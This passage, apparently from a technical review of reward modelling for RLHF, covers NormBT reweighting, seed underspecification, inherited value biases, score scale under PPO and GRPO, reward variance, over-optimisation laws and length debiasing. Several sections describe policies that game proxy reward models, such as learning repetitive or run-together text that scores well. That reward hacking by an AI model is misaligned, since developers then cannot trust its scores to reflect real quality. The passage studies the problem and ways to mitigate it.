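| Working and faulty code, ranked wrongly | −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |

The correctly ranked refusal pair changes the head more than the misranked code pair does, and the difference in how much their score gaps grow is even larger. A gradient step on one pair changes that pair's gap in proportion to $(1-\sigma(d))\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert^2$, so the refusal pair's gap grows about 16 times as much as the code pair's.

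Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound on the size of the update to the language model beneath the head. They assume that responses with similar hidden states are also affected similarly by changes in the model's weights. Under that assumption, the update is always small when the two responses' hidden states are close, but it can also be small when they are far apart.

Measurements on RewardBench support the derivation. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that, within each group, the gradient grew with the distance. Pairs in the reasoning category had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient. In many of these pairs, the two responses differ by only one decisive mistake.

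Unequal updates are not necessarily a fault. Their size affects the final weights because training is short. If developers trained only the head until the loss stopped falling, update size would affect only the speed of training. A large distance between two responses also doesn't mean that they differ only superficially, since a refusal and a harmful answer differ in an important way.

### Reweighting the pairs

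To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\bar{D}}{\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is a running average of the distance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They call the method NormBT. It makes the size of the update at the head depend almost entirely on the prediction error. Opposing labels on the same pair get the same multiplier, so the best gap for that pair doesn't change.

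They trained two small language models on two preference datasets of 80,000 pairs each, and compared accuracy on RewardBench:

| Starting model and dataset | Reasoning: Bradley–Terry | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: Bradley–Terry | Average: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
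| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Accuracy on reasoning rose by 5.3 points on average. Repeating the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs gave a similar rise of 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.1. The other categories changed little. Most of the pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly had hidden states close together, as the explanation predicts.

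Other changes to the updates produced part of the gain. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, limiting very large gradients raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, and multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference raised it to 78.1%. Removing the running average from NormBT lowered average accuracy on RewardBench to 67.8%, below that of ordinary training.

A test on *RM-Bench*, whose Hard pairs set a correct answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style, shows how much of the style problem the distance effect explains:

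| Loss | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 84.6% | 59.5% | 29.5% |
| NormBT | 83.8% | 60.7% | 32.5% |

NormBT gains 3 points on Hard and loses 0.8 on Easy, as expected from a model that relies less on style. Converting the accuracies to log-odds gives a rough estimate of how much less. The contribution of correctness, measured on Normal, rises from 0.39 to 0.43, and the average contribution of style falls from 1.29 to 1.19, a reduction of only about 8%. Either unequal updates explain a small part of these models' preference for style, or NormBT corrects them incompletely.

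Xie and colleagues trained models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, using plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Developers of language models more often use Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, and the effect could be larger or smaller with Adam. NormBT also risks amplifying noise by giving more weight to close pairs, because the label may be little more than noise when two responses are nearly identical in quality as well as wording.

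### What the pretraining seed changes

The hidden states come from the pretrained language model, so pretraining determines which differences are large when reward training begins. It also affects the scores where the labels give little guidance.

Eisenstein and colleagues isolated this effect with T5, an older Google language model. They pretrained it five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained version, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all trained on the same preferences.

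The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, the largest models averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time.

Small differences in score can change the winner among 16 similar responses, so that figure alone doesn't show a serious disagreement. The scores do show one, because reward models from other pretraining runs gave the selected responses much lower scores than the selecting model did. Models from the same run gave higher scores than those from other runs, so they apparently shared some of the selecting model's errors. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

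Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from a policy during PPO and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as PPO went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and agreement was lowest between models from different pretraining runs.

Preference data leaves a set of possible reward models that perform equally well on similar data but behave differently on other data. This is called *underspecification*. The random seed helps determine which of these models a developer gets.

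The experiment also helps separate the causes of particular errors. The labels were identical, so an error that appears with one pretraining seed and not another can't come from the labels alone. An error that all the models share more likely comes from the labels or something else they have in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found both kinds. In one example, only some reward models gave a positive score to an off-topic reply. In another, all of them gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user. The preference for verbosity therefore seems to come at least partly from the data, though the models also shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text.

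### Preferences inherited from the base model

Families of language models differ in more than their random seed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

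The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. The reward models also overvalued tokens that are common in text. Raters had no obvious reason to favour words for being common, so this preference probably comes from pretraining. Many models gave low scores to words for certain identity groups, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training against harmful content.

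In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the base model with lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for versions that asked for the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the prompt as well as the words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

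The same pattern appears in the base models before any reward training. To compare two language models, the researchers calculated, for each possible answer,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is to give the answer, and the factor in front removes answers that neither model would ever give. For the smaller instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest value of all tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest, at −0.39, behind only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

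The follow-up also includes a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same Bradley–Terry loss, settings and data. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference in values between the two was largest at the first measurement, after 1,000 steps. It then narrowed until about a third of the way through training, where it levelled off without closing. With a different dataset, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training.

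Two other reward models, trained by a different group on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed strongly. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its preferences, so ordinary training might not leave such a large difference.

Few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is greater than love, and the question has no correct answer, so it is unsurprising that the base model strongly influences how a reward model answers it. By contrast, nearly every pair contains some evidence about length and formatting. The base model still seems to affect these preferences, since the three Skywork reward models in Fein and colleagues' study penalised verbose solutions to different degrees. But these models also differ in size, and no comparable experiment shows how much of a preference for length or lists comes from pretraining.

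### Does the scalar form matter?

A reward head must combine everything it learns about a response into one number, so a bonus for style can offset a penalty for an error. But this scalar form is not the main cause of spurious features, because models without a scalar head learn them too. The hotel recommender that Moya and colleagues trained with DPO has no scalar head, yet its accuracy fell from 92% to 64% when the spurious correlation was reversed.

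Changing the loss while keeping a single score doesn't remove the incentive either. Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that scores each response separately. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, this classifier learns log-odds of 0.41 for longer responses and −0.41 for shorter ones. The gap of 0.81 is twice the Bradley–Terry gap, but it implies the same ranking.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 experimental setups, using six language models and two datasets and varying the number of labels, their error rate and how they paired the responses. The classifiers generally did as well or better, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convenient but not necessary. The comparison measured the quality of the selected responses, but not their length or formatting.

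Training also rewards a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement, for using these features if the labels are the same. The best prediction for a pair that differs only in length is still 60% for the longer response. However, a generative model can work through an answer before judging it. If this raises its accuracy at detecting errors from 75% to 95%, the evidence from correctness rises from 1.10 to 2.94, as in the first example, and the same length bonus changes far fewer rankings.

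The available comparisons fit this account but don't settle it. The generative model in *RRC* ranked responses much better than its scalar counterpart, but on RewardBench 2 the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. DPO-trained models also handled misleading style better than scalar models on *RM-Bench*, and written reasoning can't explain that difference because neither type writes out a judgement.

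Generative judges also favour formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text about as often as the scalar reward models did, and emojis far more often. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 did not favour answers for length alone, and padded answers lost.

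## What do the scale and spread of the scores do to PPO?

PPO with a KL penalty trains a policy $\pi$ to earn a high average score while staying close to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that achieves the maximum:

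$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score.

If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 2, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring one becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other.

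| Scores | β | Gap divided by β | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% and 12% |
| 9 and 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.75% and 0.25% |
| 9 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 88% and 12% |
| 103 and 101 | 1 | 2 | 88% and 12% |

Tripling the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the second response's probability to almost zero. Tripling β as well restores the original policy, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Multiplying all scores by $c$ therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by $c$. Adding 100 to both scores has no effect, because adding the same offset to every response to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels.

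The same β can therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, using reward models of three sizes. On validation data, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. β was 0.05 with both, so the penalty was 40% stronger with the smaller model, relative to the spread of its scores.

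At β = 0.05, a 1-point gap in score multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The theoretical best policy would then give nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring text. Real policies usually stop well short of this because the learning rate and the number of training steps also limit how far they move.

### Why best-of-N is less sensitive

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and N limits how far it can move from the starting model. The usual formula for its KL divergence from that model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses, whatever the scale of the scores.

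A reward model can therefore do well at best-of-N but work poorly for reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that judge coding agents' attempts to fix software problems. Picking the best of several attempts with either model raised the success rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, one model produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

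The model that worked also better separated successful attempts from failed ones across all problems, and its expected calibration error was about a third of the other's. Both models derive their scores from the probabilities of answering "yes" or "no", so they are not Bradley–Terry heads. Comparing only two models can't show which difference caused the collapse.

### Why offsets still matter during training

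PPO has to estimate how to improve the policy from a limited number of sampled responses. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each response contributes

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

which raises the response's probability in proportion to its score. An offset $c(x)$ doesn't change the average of these contributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = c(x)\,\nabla\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

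But it can make individual contributions much noisier. For example, a policy might choose between two equally likely responses and have one parameter, which raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one.

| Scores | Estimate from the better response | Estimate from the worse response | Average |
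|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 and 9 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

With scores of 1 and −1, any single sample gives the correct estimate. Adding 10 to both scores makes half of the samples point in the wrong direction. PPO would need about 100 samples to reduce the typical error to 0.5, which is still as large as the quantity it is estimating.

PPO reduces this noise by replacing the score with the *advantage*, the amount by which a response scores higher than expected. A second network, called the value function or critic, estimates the expected score from the prompt and the text written so far. If its estimates are accurate, the offset cancels out.

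The value function must then learn the offset of every prompt, including prompts it has never seen. This can be much of what it has to learn, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores vary widely between prompts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues started the value function from the reward model's weights, which already contained information about the offsets. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that starting it from an ordinary language model gave similar results in the end, and that training the value function before the policy made PPO more stable.

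Offsets also matter when developers mix learned scores with fixed numbers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any summary that didn't end properly, which penalizes such summaries only if others tend to score higher. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds, its average score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, more than the typical spread of scores within one model.

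They therefore subtracted a constant so that human-written summaries had an average score of zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but does not remove differences between prompts. In one of their examples, the largest reward model gave the starting model's finished summary a score of −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have earned a higher reward on that prompt.

### Centring, whitening, clipping and group normalisation

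Developers have several ways to adjust scores before or during training:

| Treatment | Removes | Keeps | Can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one constant from all scores | The overall offset | Prompt offsets and all gaps | Nothing |
| Subtract each prompt's average score | Prompt offsets | All gaps within a prompt | Nothing, if the average is accurate |
| Whiten: subtract the batch average, then divide by the batch's standard deviation | The overall offset and scale | Prompt offsets and the relative sizes of gaps | The strength of the KL penalty, if it is added later |
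| Clip scores at fixed limits | Extreme scores | Differences inside the limits | Differences beyond the limits, which become zero |
| GRPO: subtract the prompt's average, then divide by the standard deviation of its responses | Prompt offsets and each prompt's scale | Order and relative gaps within a prompt | Differences in importance between prompts |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) recommends shifting each prompt's scores by a constant so that their average is close to zero, which helps stabilise training across prompts. The RLOO algorithm does something similar during training. It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the average score of the others from each response's score. This removes the prompt offset without a value function and keeps the size of the gaps.

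The effect of whitening depends on whether it happens before or after the KL penalty is applied. If developers whiten the scores first, doubling the raw scores changes nothing, and a given β has roughly the same effect for every reward model. If they whiten the advantages after including the penalty, whitening rescales the score and the penalty together, so the balance between them still depends on the original scale of the scores.

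GRPO goes further and gives each prompt its own scale. Compare the first section's example, in the top row, with a group whose scores are almost identical:

| Scores for four responses | Standard deviation | After GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.707 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| 3.00, 3.01, 3.01, 3.02 | 0.00707 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 50 | 21.2 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 |

On a calibrated scale, a gap of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the better response, and a gap of 0.02 means that 50.5% do. GRPO's normalisation makes it push the policy equally hard in both cases. When all the responses are about equally good, the small differences in score may come mostly from wording, format or errors in the reward model, and the normalisation magnifies them 100 times as much as a gap of 2.

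The third row shows the opposite problem. One extreme score accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the other three responses get almost the same normalised score. The normalisation also limits the influence of the extreme score, because no normalised score in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses and 3.9 for sixteen.

GRPO also changes the relation between score scale and β. Multiplying every score by $c$ has no effect, since the standard deviation grows by the same factor. In the original version of GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation $s$ is equivalent to keeping the raw scores and using a penalty coefficient of $\beta s$. Relative to the raw scores, the penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts where the scores give the least evidence about which response is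 better.

### What experiments on these treatments found

Zheng and colleagues tested many of these adjustments on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese language model in 2023. Under ordinary PPO, the scores rose and the training loss looked healthy, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had started to produce longer responses in a few repetitive patterns that scored unusually well.

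Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. The researchers then normalised the scores and clipped them:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the limit. This made training more stable. With wider limits, the policy changed more and reached higher scores later on, but the higher scores did not mean better responses. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect.

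Even a tight limit of $\delta = 0.3$ seemed only to delay the problem, because the policy's KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising. If the scores follow a bell curve, this limit clips about 76% of them, so the reward mostly reflects whether a response is above or below average. The policy can still raise that reward by repeating whatever pattern scores above average.

Training stayed stable over the long run only with a penalty on the KL divergence or one that keeps the policy's output varied. Zheng and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.05 and called it critical, while Bai and colleagues had seen little effect from a much smaller one. Different score scales may explain part of the disagreement, though the models and data also differed. The recommended recipe, PPO-max, combines normalised and clipped rewards with a KL penalty and several other measures, and training with it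 remained stable for 10,000 steps.

In 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening. Whitening produced shorter summaries, and the GPT-3.5 judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening mainly affected length.

The code offers a possible explanation. PPO's reward consists of a KL penalty at every token and the reward model's score at the last one. The whitening function divides these rewards by their standard deviation but then restores their original average, $m$. A reward $v$ becomes

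$$\frac{v-m}{s}+m = \frac{v}{s} + m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

so every token receives the same extra amount. This amount is negative when $m$ is positive and $s$ is below 1, in which case each additional token costs reward. The researchers didn't test whether this caused the shorter summaries.

More recent experiments often replace PPO's value function with a comparison between responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, used GRPO with β = 0.02 and the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model. But Malik and colleagues still used PPO in 2025 to test their reward models.

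### When the scores differ too little

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's likely responses, the policy gradient is small even when the ranking is correct. In the example with two equally likely responses, a score gap of 2 gives a gradient of 0.5, and a gap of 0.02 with the same correct ranking gives only 0.005.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses:

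$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

They prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

if everything else stays the same. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof has to rule out the possibility that a small initial gradient grows quickly. It does so by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low.

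A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model with perfect accuracy, and quickly from one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good response. This is an extreme case, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that accuracy is harmful. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Multiplying the scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$ without adding information. The researchers therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard and trained five new ones on its judgements. The new models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and how many from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers also made a version of ArmoRM with the same ranking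 but smaller gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

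The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO, which keeps the size of the gaps between scores. The version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall.

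After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models. The researchers built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy partly reflects their choice of models.

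High variance alone doesn't ensure the largest gain in true reward, either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score but not the largest increase in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, which fits the theory, since the same model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly.

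Zheng and colleagues found a related result in 2023. Their reward models were almost as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO worked poorly with the 200-step version. Small score gaps early in training could be one reason, though the researchers did not measure the variance.

### Over-optimisation

A policy that keeps raising its reward-model score eventually stops improving and can get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the proxies. Because they knew the gold score of every response, they could measure when raising the proxy score stopped raising the gold score.

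For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and has vanished by 148. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

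Gao and colleagues also found that, in their setup, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. This is consistent with the formula for the best policy, in which β controls how far the scores move the policy but doesn't correct the scores.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues saw over-optimisation in two runs with 1-billion-parameter models. The policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and received higher total rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. Some outputs ran whole sentences together without spaces. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a KL divergence of 85 is only 4.25 points, so such text would increase the total reward if the reward model overrated it by more than that.

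More preference data allows a policy to move further before it gets worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, which are normally distributed in this model, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles that for best-of-N sampling. The best of $n$ random draws from this distribution lies about $\sigma_R\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and selecting it requires a KL divergence of about $\log n$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, they cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those responses.

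The bound implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, but the returns from adding comparisons are small. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each with a scalar reward head. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy could reach. With the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

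Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment is strong evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The results were similar for best-of-N and a direct approximation of the best policy under a KL penalty. The researchers did not train policies with PPO or use human labels.

### Why extreme scores are dangerous

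Because the best policy depends exponentially on the scores, one large error can outweigh many accurate scores. Suppose the starting model writes a piece of nonsense once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 14 points above everything else. At β = 1, its weight grows by a factor of $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, and the best policy writes it 55% of the time. At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.7 points has the same effect. Best-of-16 would rarely produce this text, since it appears in only about one in 60,000 sets of 16 samples.

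*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces much of the trouble to the length of the hidden-state vectors, meaning their mathematical norm and not the number of words in the response. The score of a linear head is

$$r = w^{\top}h = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the head's weights and the hidden state. If two hidden states point in the same direction but one is three times as long, its score is three times as large. The paper finds that these norms become too widely dispersed during Bradley–Terry training, which makes the reward model overconfident and less reliable on unfamiliar text.

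The proposed remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. It resembles the term that Eisenstein and colleagues apply to each pair, but it is looser because a pair with high scores can offset a pair with low scores. Like that term, it doesn't limit extreme scores directly, so it can limit them only through its effect on the hidden states.

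The method, applied to strong data and 8-billion-parameter models, improved accuracy on complex preference tasks by more than 5% over the best existing reward models of that size. A policy trained with RLOO against such a model wrote responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark judged by a language model. RLOO already subtracts prompt offsets, so centring the scores can't by itself explain this gain. The penalty must also have changed the score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

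### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the sigmoid, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid itself:

$$u_1 = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad u_2 = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

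Here $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. On a calibrated scale, $u_2$ is the probability that people prefer the new response to the reference.

| Score above the reference | Log-sigmoid reward | Sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

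The log-sigmoid and sigmoid transformations both preserve the ranking within a prompt, so they don't affect best-of-N. Under PPO, they reward improving a poor response more than raising a good one from 4 points above the reference to 8. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit and penalizes bad responses in proportion to their score, while the sigmoid flattens at both ends.

The ceiling limits how strongly the best policy can favour any response. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores at the reference level, the other can become at most $2^{1/\beta}$ times as likely under the log-sigmoid and $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ times as likely under the sigmoid. These limits are 2 and 1.6 at β = 1, but about 1 million and 22,000 at β = 0.05, so a bounded reward still needs a suitable β.

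The result also depends on the score scale and the reference. If the reward model's gaps are too large, most responses fall on the flat parts of the curve and receive almost the same reward. The reward variance is then low, which Razin and colleagues argue makes the policy learn slowly. Slower learning helps when the remaining differences are mostly errors, but it also delays real improvements.

GRPO can undo much of this effect. If four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 8 points above the reference, their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.98 and 1. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation spreads them to −1.6, 0.0, 0.6 and 1.0, so training again pushes the policy strongly to raise scores that are already high.

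## Can the unwanted features be removed?

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers can correct the finished scores, change the reward head, edit the hidden states or change the training pairs. Each approach has reduced the effect of its target feature on the reward in at least some tests. But the repairs have side effects, and some appear only when a policy trains against the repaired model.

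### Correcting the finished scores

The simplest repair leaves the reward model alone. Huang, Qiu and colleagues, who measured length effects in 33 open reward models, treat each score as a sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b\big(\text{len}(y)\big)$$

They assume that responses of different lengths are equally good on average, so any trend in the average score as length increases must be bias. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve $\hat b$, and the corrected score is

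$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat b\big(\text{len}(y)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is normally 1. This *locally weighted regression* needs no preference labels and no access to the model's weights. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points over the 33 models.

Lamparth and colleagues report that the best value of $\gamma$ on RewardBench was about 1.4, which removes more than the whole trend. If the assumption held exactly, removing that much should not help. The good answers in RewardBench may therefore be somewhat shorter than the assumption implies, in which case part of the gain comes from a mild length penalty that happens to suit this benchmark.

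Developers can also introduce a length penalty by fitting the curve to responses from many prompts at once. In the earlier example with three prompts, length had no effect within any prompt, but responses to prompts that called for longer answers scored higher. A straight line through all nine responses rises by 0.0076 points per word. Subtracting it takes 1.5 more points from the 600-word travel plan than from the 400-word one, although both originally scored 5.

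Fein and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the method to their five reward models. On AlpacaEval responses, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. The average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the four newer models changed from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On school mathematics, by contrast, the correction made all four newer models favour longer solutions. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downwards.

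### Giving length its own head

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality during training. The reward model has two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of their scores, $r_Q + r_L$. An extra term in the loss controls what each head learns:

$$\big|\text{corr}(r_Q,\text{len})\big| - \text{corr}(r_L,\text{len})$$

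This term is lowest when the quality head's score has no correlation with length and the length head's score follows length perfectly. Another term pushes the two heads' weights to be perpendicular. After training, the developers discard the length head and use only the quality head's score, $r_Q$.

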